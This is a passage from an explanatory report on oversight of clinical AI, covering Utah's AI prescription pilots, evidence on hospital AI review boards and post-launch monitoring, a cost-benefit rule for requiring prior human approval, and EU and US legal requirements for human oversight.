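Each renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but from phase 2 onwards that physician may not have seen it before it took effect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the licensing standards for the responsible professionals have not changed. That is hard to reconcile with the original agreement, in which the Division promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. An injured patient can still sue, but the state has given up one of its usual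 ways to hold that physician accountable.

It is unclear how many of the May proposals became binding. The FAQ lists only two changes to Doctronic's contract: the new rule of 250 prescriptions per drug group, and the removal of flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache tablets. The State of Utah slides also mention better access to records, clearer liability terms and clearer procedures for certain drugs, but give no details.

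### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah's experiment moved beyond renewals in October 2026, when Nolla Health announced that it had state permission for an AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the software chooses from a set of approved creams and gels. It may not prescribe tablets, treat severe acne or treat anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

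ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages. Two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 more, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews each case afterwards, at least once a week. After that, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation and side effect. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

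Acne is a sensible place to start because a poor choice of cream seldom does lasting damage. For the same reason, 100 patients without a serious adverse event would be weak evidence that the system prescribes well, since an error-prone system would probably get the same result. The agreement rate and the checks on who should not get treatment are more informative.

Nolla's rules improve on Doctronic's original agreement in one important way. The state requires companies in this kind of programme to report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours. Once a company reports one, the AI immediately stops acting alone and physicians go back to reviewing every case, without waiting for a meeting to decide whether the problem is serious enough.

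Two more programmes had state approval but had not begun by early October (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. The health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have also signed on to the state's experiment (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). In its slides, the State of Utah asked the medical board to help assess about 40 further proposals. That is a lot of work for a small office that must also audit the companies already in the programme.

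Federal law could still interfere. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs FDA review, and whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe. The Office says its agreements leave the FDA's authority intact, which is true but does not answer either question.

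In July, seven months into the programme, Doctronic's physicians were still approving every renewal, though Perrone reported that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. Neither the Office's October FAQ nor the October news reports describe any Utah programme that had begun issuing prescriptions without prior approval. Doctronic's original 12 months ended that month, and the Office had to decide whether to extend them. All the results Utah has published so far come from renewals that a physician had to approve first.

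## What is known about whether oversight boards work

Utah's published results show how often physicians agreed with an AI, but not whether the state's oversight made patients safer. Most of what hospitals have published about their own boards doesn't show whether patients became safer either. A board can exist without checking a tool after launch, check it regularly but miss faults, or find faults without making patients better off. There is good evidence that boards exist and fair evidence that hospitals monitor their tools, but much less evidence that monitoring finds problems or improves care.

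### Committees are common

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of US hospitals. In 2024, 71% of hospitals had health-record systems with predictive AI, which is software that classifies patients or gives them a risk score. Of these hospitals, 66% had a committee or task force specifically for predictive AI that was accountable for evaluating the software.

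About three-quarters named more than one accountable group, and a quarter named four. These groups could be the three lines of oversight that Divakaran recommends, or each could be assuming that another is checking.

*Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of US health systems had some form of AI steering committee, but only 10% had an automated inventory of the AI tools they were running. Censinet, which co-sponsored the survey, sells risk-management software to hospitals and benefits if they worry about this gap. A small clinic can track its tools in a spreadsheet instead, but a committee can't review a tool it doesn't know about.

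Some committees handle many tools. Hussein and colleagues note that Duke University Health System's review process covered 52 models when its creators described it.

### Monitoring after launch

Hospitals in the 2024 survey also reported whether they evaluated their predictive AI:

| Activity | At least some models | All or most models | Respondent did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
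| Testing for bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Testing has become more thorough. In 2023, 63% of hospitals tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% tested them for bias. The 2023 survey had no question about monitoring after launch.

Only about 3% of hospitals said they did no monitoring, but another 18% didn't know. That is worrying because the organisers wanted answers from the person who knew most about each hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the AI, a warning may take a long time to reach somebody who can act on it.

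These figures probably make monitoring look better than it is. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and Chang and colleagues could adjust for size and location but not for hospitals' reluctance to admit that they have no monitoring. The results also don't distinguish a weekly audit of patients' records from a yearly look at the vendor's dashboard. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* says the question covered evaluation with data from the hospital or its health system. One central test could therefore count for every hospital in a large system, even if some of them treat quite different patients.

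The survey is also out of date because it covers monitoring only for predictive AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. AI scribes were the most common use, at 73% of hospitals, and 32% had a chatbot for patients. The paper does not report how many hospitals monitor these tools. A hospital can automatically compare a predictive model's risk scores with later diagnoses, but someone has to read an AI scribe's clinic note to find an instruction it invented.

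Generative AI can also multiply the number of things to review. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a tool that lets clinicians write reusable tasks for searching patients' records. Clinicians ran 752 tasks 15,322 times in total, and two tasks completed central review for use across the organisation. When the organisation restricted who could write tasks, clinicians developed them in personal documents that nobody oversaw. The paper therefore recommends letting anyone write a task, logging every use, and reviewing a task more closely as more people use it. That seems sensible if somebody reads the logs. But the average task ran only about 20 times, and a rarely used task, which would get less review, can still mislead a doctor about a serious illness.

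### The research literature on monitoring

Researchers recommend monitoring much more often than they describe it. El Arab and colleagues reviewed 25 earlier reviews and cite work by Andersen and colleagues on 39 publications about monitoring clinical AI. Only nine of the 39 described a method that anyone had tested or used in a clinic. Three addressed fairness between patient groups, and one of those described a method in clinical use. Most of the 39 were opinion papers, simulations or narrative accounts.

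The agreement among the 25 reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them may draw on the same influential papers. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) instead examined original studies of AI after its development. It included 18, only some of which monitored AI in live care. The live studies came mostly from high-income countries, and many were in radiology. The search left out hospitals' unpublished reports, so actual practice may be better than the literature suggests.

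*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of clinical AI deployments across 12 studies. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. The article is a short blog post that doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the studies.

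The title also overstates the result. A team that writes a paper about a launch may not mention what happens a year later, so a lack of reported oversight doesn't prove there was none. The result can also be compatible with the 79% of hospitals that reported some monitoring, because a data team that checks a model's accuracy every quarter is monitoring it, even if no clinician has a formal role.

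### What boards have found

Hospitals' own accounts provide better evidence that boards stop tools before launch than that they find faults afterwards. CommonSpirit's committee has rejected 17 proposed uses, but this doesn't show that it can find faults in running tools. The one UW Health tool that never went live is a more useful example, because Liao and colleagues explain that it performed poorly in testing.

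Testing a tool silently on local patients often exposes problems of this kind. El Arab and colleagues cite a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues of 75 silent evaluations, in which tools often performed worse than they had in earlier tests on past data. A board that requires a silent test therefore has a good chance of finding such problems before patients are at risk.

Evidence from after launch is harder to interpret. Liao and colleagues argue that UW Health's monitoring worked, and their evidence is that the hospital replaced some models with better ones and retired two it no longer needed. Their definition of retirement excludes removal for errors or poor performance, and they report no removals of that kind. This could be because all the tools worked well or because the hospital's sub-committees missed faults.

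*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how an NHS trust studied cases where its fracture-detection AI and its clinicians disagreed, and reviewed how the launch had gone. The trust found problems in both the software and its own procedures, with recurring gaps in safety, staffing, procurement and monitoring, and used these findings to write a checklist for later projects. Staff have since used the checklist on other tools, which shows that it is usable but not that it prevents errors.

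Boards may also use the wrong measures. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a plan for monitoring an AI scribe used by 20 clinicians in 8,527 consultations. The plan measured time spent on notes and clinician burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. A board relying on those measures could report success even if the scribe was adding fabricated instructions to take aspirin.

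The same paper describes a broader system for an AI agent in a health record, combining controlled experiments, tests of the scoring rules, clinicians' feedback, technical monitoring and costs. It shows that a health system can run these together, but not whether doing so finds more faults than a simpler arrangement.

All these accounts come from the institutions themselves, which couldn't report faults they never found and may have left out embarrassing ones. None gives the total number of faults, so nobody can calculate what share the reviewers caught.

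### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known case of a review exposing a weak tool concerns the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published the outside test that Sánchez cites, which they ran on patients at their own hospital. They measured the model's AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The sepsis model scored 0.63, which *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes as far below its advertised performance. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, it flagged only a third of the patients who developed sepsis.

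*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that a hospital's AI committee withdrew a sepsis model that was raising spurious alerts in April 2020, after COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of the paper's authors chaired the committee. This is one of the clearest published examples of a board stopping a tool because it no longer worked properly.

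Staff notice many false alerts within days, but missed cases raise no alert, so someone has to find them by checking which patients who had sepsis were flagged by the model.

Checking what share of sepsis cases a model catches doesn't take a large study. If a hospital expects the model to catch 60% of cases but the model really catches 33%, it will catch about 17 of 50 patients with sepsis instead of 30. A model that truly caught 60% would do that badly in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such checks. A large hospital sees 50 cases within weeks, but a small one with ten a year would need five years.

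The Michigan patients were in hospital in 2018 and 2019, so other users of the model waited more than a year and a half for the published results. By then, hundreds of hospitals were using it. Some may have found the same weakness without telling others, which is a good reason for hospitals to share audit results.

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. In the 2026 test, 13% to 26% of the current version's alerts were correct when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases. The old version caught a third of cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. The two studies involved different hospitals and defined sepsis differently, but the current version looks clearly better.

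El Arab and colleagues cite a systematic review that found performance varied markedly between hospitals, so a good result at one hospital can't replace a test at another.

Epic might have revised the model even without the Michigan study, so the study may not have caused the improvement. The 2026 study measured how well the model predicts sepsis, but not whether fewer patients die of it.

### No controlled comparison of boards

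Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of patient outcomes in hospitals with and without an AI oversight board. El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring led to action more readily when a hospital had a set way to correct problems, but they caution that their findings are not validated standards for oversight.

Simply comparing hospitals that have boards with hospitals that don't would mislead. Hospitals in large systems are much more likely to use predictive AI than independent ones (86% against 37% in 2024), and they probably also have more money and specialists. If their patients did better, the board might not be the reason. Comparing one hospital before and after it sets up a board is also risky, because a board that looks for errors will record more of them, which could make the hospital seem more dangerous even if it is becoming safer.

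A health system could run a fairer test by introducing audits at its clinics in random order and using the clinics still waiting as a comparison. Reviewers who don't know which clinics have started would judge a random sample from all of them. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* recommends that evaluators choose their outcomes in advance and agree on how to separate a tool's effect from those of other improvement projects, and a trial of a board would need the same precautions.

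Such a trial would be large. Suppose audits halve the rate of seriously wrong renewals, from 0.2% to 0.1%. The researchers would need to review about 23,500 renewals from clinics with audits, and the same number from clinics without them, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten minutes each, that is about 7,800 hours of work, and the real number would be higher because errors within one clinic tend to have a common cause. The trial would have to be larger still to show that fewer patients were harmed.

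A board could also improve every audit score without measurably improving patients' health, much as the AI at Penda's clinics improved physicians' ratings of care without clearly reducing treatment failures.

### What audit and feedback does for clinicians

Researchers have extensively tested a related idea, measuring clinicians' work and showing them the results. *Audit and feedback* (Ivers et al., 2025), the latest Cochrane review of the subject, included 292 studies, many of which targeted prescribing or test ordering. Feedback raised the share of cases in which clinicians followed the desired practice by an average of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

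The median improvement was 2.7 points, and a quarter of the results showed no improvement. Feedback tended to help more where initial performance was poor.

These results apply best to the people who use clinical AI. Suppose pharmacists who approve the renewal agent's output open scanned letters in 60% of the cases that have one. If the board sends each pharmacist her own figure, an effect of average size would raise that share to about 66%. The gain would justify the small effort of sending a monthly email, but pharmacists would still leave about a third of the letters unopened.

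The results of the Cochrane trials carry over much less well to software. A clinician may forget or disagree with feedback, but a successful repair to the agent applies to every later patient. A board that gets a fault repaired could therefore do far more good than the average feedback trial. A board could also do no good if the vendor ignores its finding or the next update brings the fault back. The trials also start from a known standard and a way to measure it, while a board often has to discover what is going wrong first.

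Ivers and colleagues found that feedback had larger effects when it showed individual rather than team results, compared them with those of top performers or a benchmark, and included a plan for improvement. These patterns come from comparing different studies, so they are less certain than the overall effect. They still suggest that a board should send findings to a named owner with a specific action, instead of circulating a dashboard to everyone.

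### Lessons from research ethics boards

Research ethics boards resemble AI oversight boards more closely, since both bring several professions together to approve or refuse proposals. US law has required them for much federally funded research for decades, but there is little evidence about whether they protect people. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 studies of US boards, which mostly documented differences in how boards applied the same rules, how long they took and what they decided. Abbott and Grady called for meaningful measures of effectiveness. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office was still urging federal agencies to examine how to measure effectiveness.

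In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, Green and colleagues (2006) found that boards at 43 sites of the US veterans' health system handled the same observational study differently. One site exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. Two sites insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants.

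AI boards could easily be as inconsistent, since they too apply general principles to unfamiliar proposals. A cheap way to find out would be to send 20 boards the same fictional proposal with three serious flaws and count how many each board catches.

The comparison with ethics boards is less discouraging for the work AI boards do after launch. Much of an ethics board's work is judging written plans. An AI board with good logs can check what the software did in thousands of patients' cases, so it has much less excuse for not measuring its own performance.

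### How a board can test itself

Four measures cover most of the work, though each can make a board look better than it is:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Days from the first affected patient until somebody recognises the fault | Faults that nobody has found don't count |
| Known test errors found | Planted errors that reviewers report, as a share of all those planted | Staff may plant errors that are easy to spot |
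| Findings closed on time | Findings that an independent auditor confirms as closed by the due date, as a share of all those due | A board can set late dates or close the easy findings first |
| Repeat failures | Closed findings whose cause returns within a year | Nobody may look for the old fault again |

At the invented clinics, the pharmacist found the fault in version 4.2 a week after its release. The older fault, which involved letters where only the letterhead was readable, had gone unnoticed for about six months. The average, about three months, describes neither fault, so the board should list each serious fault separately, with the number of patients it affected before detection.

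It should also record how long each later step took, because a long wait for a repair matters much less if patients are safe in the meantime. The clinics began holding the risky renewals the afternoon the pharmacist found the first case, installed the repair 29 days later and closed the finding after 64 days.

Of the four measures, only planted errors show what the board misses. Someone outside the review team should create them for fictional patients, keep the answers secret, and make sure no test prescription can reach a pharmacy. If the pharmacist finds 14 of 20 errors, her detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 85%. If she finds 70 of 100, the interval narrows to between 60% and 78%. The clinics could spread 100 test cases over a year.

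The board should plant some errors among the agent's 10,000 monthly renewals, before anybody selects cases for review. Otherwise it tests the reviewer but not the selection. In the earlier example, the triggers flag 60% of serious errors, the pharmacist has time to read 40% of flagged cases, and she recognises 70% of the errors she reads:

share of serious errors found = 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 17%

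A board that reported only her 70% would overstate its performance fourfold. The calculation also shows that spending money on more pharmacist hours could help more than improving recognition. More hours could raise the 40% to 100% and the result to 42%, while perfect recognition with current hours would raise the result only to 24%.

A board can detect a recurring fault without finding every wrong renewal it causes. If a fault causes six wrong renewals a month and the pharmacist has a 17% chance of finding each, she has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one that month. Rare faults are much easier to miss, so the test cases should include some faults that occur only once.

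Boards should report closure rates by severity, because an overall rate can hide serious open findings. A board that has closed 36 of 40 findings has a 90% closure rate, even if three of the four still open involve dangerous drugs. To detect repeat failures, staff should rerun the original test cases after every update.

The board should also count the harm and delay it causes, such as patients running out of tablets during a suspension or months of delay in approving useful tools. Repeat failures alone are not enough to judge a board by, because it could prevent them all by switching off every tool.

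## Deciding which AI decisions may take effect without prior approval

A board can work out whether prior approval does more good than harm if it knows how often the AI is wrong and how many of the AI's errors reviewers catch.

### A rule for when to require approval

Suppose a share e of the AI's outputs are wrong, and a reviewer who must approve each one catches a share s of the errors. If an error does harm h, approval prevents e × s × h of harm per case on average, as in the escalation rule. But the reviewer also overrules a share f of the correct outputs, and each of those mistakes does harm k. Every case also has a cost c, for the reviewer's time and the patient's wait. Approval prevents more harm than it causes when:

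e × s × h > (1 − e) × f × k + c

The board has to measure h, k and c on the same scale. Suppose it assigns 10 points to an error, 2 points to a wrongly overruled output, and 0.02 points per case to the time and delay of review. Suppose also that the reviewer catches half the errors and overrules 1% of the correct outputs.

| AI's error rate | Harm prevented per case | Harm and cost per case | Approval worthwhile? |
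|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.050 | 0.040 | Yes |
| 0.5% | 0.025 | 0.040 | No |

The two sides are equal when e = (f × k + c) / (s × h + f × k), which is about 0.8% here. By the rule of three, a board would need about 375 random cases without an error to be confident that the AI's error rate is below this threshold.

The result depends heavily on how many errors the reviewer catches. The physicians who checked AI-drafted messages caught only a third of the faulty ones. At that detection rate, the break-even error rate rises to 1.2%, so approval is no longer worthwhile for an AI that is wrong 1% of the time.

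However, the rule can lead a board to drop approval because the reviewer is poor, even when the AI is unsafe. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer catches only one error in 20, approval prevents 0.025 points of harm per case. That is less than its burden of 0.039 points, so the rule supports dropping approval. The AI would then do 0.5 points of harm per case, and the clinic should probably stop using it. The rule only compares an AI with approval to the same AI without it, so the board first has to decide whether to use the AI at all.

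Having a careful pharmacist approve every renewal by the renewal agent would prevent 0.014 points of harm per case (0.2% × 70% × 10) at a cost of 0.040. For renewals with an unreadable document, approval would prevent 0.35 points per case, so the rule supports holding those renewals for approval and letting most others take effect without it.

### Checking before or soon after

The clinics could also review every renewal shortly after it takes effect, as Utah plans to do in its second phase. The staff time and the wrongly overruled renewals would be about the same either way. If a reviewer who finds an error later can still prevent a share u of the harm, then approving first is better when:

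e × s × h × (1 − u) > w

Here w is the average harm from making patients wait. Suppose w is 0.01 points, e is 1%, and s and h are as before. If a pharmacist reads a prescription renewal the next morning and can still prevent 90% of the harm, approving it first would prevent only 0.005 points more. That is less than the harm from waiting, so the patient should get her tablets straight away. If the AI sets a chemotherapy dose that nobody can undo, approving it first prevents 0.05 points more and is clearly worth the wait.

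This comparison doesn't apply to a monthly audit of 5% of cases, because most patients who got a wrong renewal would never have it reviewed.

### What the rule leaves out

A low average error rate can hide the risk of a rare but serious failure. Suppose that each month there is a one-in-500 chance that a bad update makes 20% of the 10,000 renewals seriously wrong. That adds only 0.04 percentage points to the long-run error rate, but in the bad month 2,000 patients would get a dangerous renewal. A pharmacist approving each renewal would have to reject a fifth of them and would raise the alarm that morning. The clinics can get much of that protection more cheaply than by having a pharmacist approve every renewal if they try each update on 100 patients first.

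Reed and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models may behave alike without anyone planning it. Their main example is finance, but a fault in a model that many clinics share would also affect all their patients, so several hospitals could have the same problems at the same time.

Using one average error rate for all patients can also be unfair. In the earlier example, 2% of renewals for kidney patients were seriously wrong, compared with 0.1% for everyone else. If a reviewer catches half the errors, approval prevents 0.10 points of harm for each kidney patient and 0.005 for each other patient. A board that used only the overall rate would drop approval for everyone. Applying the rule to each group separately protects kidney patients but makes them wait longer, so clinics should give them a fast review queue.

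The rule also leaves out consent. A patient may not want software to decide about her treatment even if it makes fewer mistakes than a pharmacist, and the formula doesn't count going against her wishes as a harm. Where a human decision is practical, the clinics can offer one to anyone who asks, as Utah requires of Doctronic.

Some benefits of human involvement have little to do with catching errors. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* points out that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a visit and check on other health problems. An AI agent that renewed prescriptions on its own would remove that opportunity, even if it made no mistakes.

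### Autonomous AI already in use

The best-established example is eye screening for people with diabetes. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which gives a result without a clinician reading the images. A staff member photographs the patient's retinas. If the software finds more than mild diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels), the patient goes to an eye specialist. Otherwise, the patient returns for screening in a year.

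*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) tested the system on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The system identified 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others.

Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend that a physician review the findings of retinopathy screening software to avoid false positives. That review seems misdirected, since a patient with a positive result already sees a specialist. The patients at risk are those the software wrongly clears, roughly one in eight of those with disease. Retinopathy usually develops slowly, so next year's screening may still catch it in time if they come back.

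*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 164 young people. All of those offered the AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. Much of this difference probably came from having a camera in the clinic. A specialist could have read the same photographs remotely, but the patient would then have left without a result.

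In June 2026 the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for an AI that talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their drug doses, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026). The patient's clinician sets limits in advance, and the AI can change the dose within them without anyone approving each change. Other boards could copy this arrangement, provided the clinician chooses the limits for each patient rather than accepting the default.

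### Replacing one of two mammogram readers

In breast screening, AI can replace one of the two radiologists, which reduces human checking without eliminating it.

In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower and colleagues (2023) compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists, using mammograms from 55,581 women in Stockholm. One radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, and two radiologists found 250. However, both radiologists and the AI examined every mammogram, and radiologists discussed the suspicious ones before recalling anyone. The result is therefore good evidence about detection, but it doesn't show how a radiologist would behave after months of knowing that the other reader was a machine.

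A much larger British trial, EDITH, should help. It will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether software can replace the second reader, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*. It has no results yet. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the start of recruitment but warns that the trial won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

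Doctors disagree about how much work to give AI. In *AI Reads First*, Blackstone (2026) describes two radiologists who want AI to take over their paperwork and leave the images to people. Blackstone, also a physician, replies that "paperwork never missed a cancer" and cites the extra cancers found with AI in the Swedish MASAI trial. But a radiologist still read every mammogram in that trial, so it supports using AI to help with the reading and is much weaker evidence for letting AI clear a woman on its own.

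### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight does not require a person to approve each output. European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text, which obliges makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
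- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or ignore, override or reverse an output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Only remote biometric identification requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, and even that rule has exceptions. A renewal agent that acts without prior approval could therefore comply. Compliance would be much harder for an AI that gave irreversible treatment on its own, because reversing its output would not undo the treatment.

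Article 14, like the logging rules, will not apply until December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage and August 2028 for medical devices. It was delayed partly because the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have since published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

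Article 14 may also end up narrower for medical devices. The 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex gives the Commission power to ease the logging rules for devices, and that power also covers Article 14. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

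Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's approach to automation bias concentrates on the maker and does too little about the design and working conditions that cause it. For example, a pharmacist who understands automation bias may still be unable to check a renewal properly in two minutes.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives European patients a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them significantly. The right has exceptions, including explicit consent, so a European clinic would need legal advice before it let an agent refuse prescriptions.

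### What US states require

US states tend to require approval for particular kinds of decision, and they are strictest about therapy. Manatt Health reports that new laws in Colorado and Maine forbid licensed professionals to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or produce treatment plans that nobody reviews. Vermont requires a mental health professional to review and approve any service that uses AI. Texas requires doctors to personally review everything AI writes in medical records, according to PYMNTS.

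In insurance, most of these laws cover denials, and their wording can make a big difference. AMA's *State legislative update* says that in Arizona, the medical director who reviews a denial must use independent medical judgment. According to Mondaq's *State legislatures consider oversight of artificial intelligence in health insurance decisions*, an Oklahoma bill would also require a qualified person to review each decision, but it would not require independent judgment or stop the reviewer from relying on the AI. A reviewer could therefore comply by agreeing with the AI every time.

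Some states add checks after the fact. Maryland insurers must let the state audit their AI tools, the Kansas Legislative Research Department reports. From January 2027, Colorado will require both a professional's review before a denial and regular audits of the AI's accuracy, according to RISE.

By contrast, bills in Idaho and Iowa would have licensed autonomous AI providers. They proposed a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice, licence tiers based on how independently the AI works, and a two-year provisional licence under state supervision. Manatt Health did not expect either bill to pass in 2026 because both legislatures had adjourned.

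### Meaningful human control

Laws that require a human reviewer assume that the reviewer keeps people in control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions for such control. The paper is mainly about autonomous weapons, but its account is meant to cover other systems too.

The first is *tracking*, which means that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. A renewal agent tracks the clinics' reasons if it stops when a patient's potassium is high, because the clinics check potassium to avoid harming her.

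The second is *tracing*, which requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for what it does.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. A pharmacist who accepts a summary without opening the scanned letter is no more responsive to the potassium result than the agent was. An agent that reliably stops when potassium is high could satisfy the tracking condition even if nobody were watching.

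### Do audits and appeals meet the two conditions?

A log audit can test whether the agent tracks the reasons that matter. Staff take a logged request, change one fact, and run it again. If the agent renews lisinopril whether potassium is normal or high, it fails the test. Staff can also change facts that shouldn't matter, such as the patient's name, to check that the decision stays the same.

Finding a fault doesn't improve tracking until somebody fixes it. In the March case, the clinics added a temporary check the same afternoon, and from then on the agent and the check together tracked the right reason. If a board takes six months to act, the system fails the tracking condition for those six months, however good the audits are. Audits also can't detect a failure to track a reason that nobody thought to test.

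Appeals let patients give reasons that only they know, such as an upcoming trip or having stopped a drug because it made them dizzy. But patients mostly appeal refusals, so appeals do little to show when the agent approves too much.

Tracing is harder because the log can show that version 4.2 renewed the prescription, but a software version can't be held responsible. The clinics need a named owner who knew before launch what the agent could and could not read and had the power to restrict it. If nobody tested the agent on scanned letters, nobody could have understood the risk, but the board can still hold the medical director responsible for launching it without that test.

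Reed and colleagues cite Fraser and Suzor's argument that accountability requires the same person to have both knowledge and control. Since the vendor and the hospital each have only part of the information, the contract should require the vendor to tell the owner about known faults.

Some institutions have tried to use the software as an excuse. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system wrongly flagged thousands of people for suspected fraud, the authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate. Reed and colleagues report that the data protection regulator rejected this argument, holding that an organisation is responsible for the output of such a system if it uses one.

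Utah's arrangement with Doctronic does a poor job of tracing responsibility, because the physician named on a prescription renewal may not see it beforehand or face discipline for it. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-screening software, takes a better approach by accepting liability for the software's diagnostic errors when clinics use it as intended.

### Who gets the blame

Prior approval attaches a person's name to every AI output, but that person may not be the one responsible for an error. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes this problem. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors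 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to take over flying that automation normally did for them, and they received much of the blame.

The pharmacist who approves 200 renewals a day is in a similar position. If a renewal injures a patient, the record will show that she approved it. In medicine, even the patient may be blamed, according to work by Ranisch and colleagues that Kandikatla and Radeljić cite.

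Later review does not necessarily solve this. A log showing that the pharmacist opened a letter for three seconds makes her look careless unless it also shows that 90 other renewals were waiting for her. The clinics should log the length of the queue along with her actions.

State lawmakers have proposed shifting liability in opposite directions. A California bill, AB 2575, would stop AI companies from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the output. A Missouri bill would extend malpractice to clinicians who rely too much on AI. The two rules could coexist, but the Missouri rule alone would make the crumple zone worse. As of its summer 2026 tracker, Manatt Health had found no state that had passed an AI liability bill that year.

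Ben Green (2022) goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examined 41 such policies. Green argues that people cannot do the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable. The same objection can be made to the risk-rating scale that gives an AI scribe full credit for a physician's signature.

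Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review its case. Audits need the same kind of evidence, because a board that audits 200 renewals a month and finds nothing can also make a flawed agent look trustworthy.

### What the human is there to do

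Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is for. They list nine roles. Log audits and appeals can fill some of them:

| Role | What the person does | Can audits and appeals do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors and bias | For later patients, and sometimes for this one |
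| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system in an emergency | No, somebody must be on call |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | Yes, on appeal |
| Dignitary | Treats the patient as a person | Partly, if she knows she can appeal |
| Accountability | Answers for the outcome | Only with a named owner |
| Stand-in | Shows that a human took part | No |
| Friction | Slows the system down | No |
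| Warm body | Keeps a job for a person | Only for a few reviewers |
| Interface | Helps people use the system | No, staff must be there at the time |

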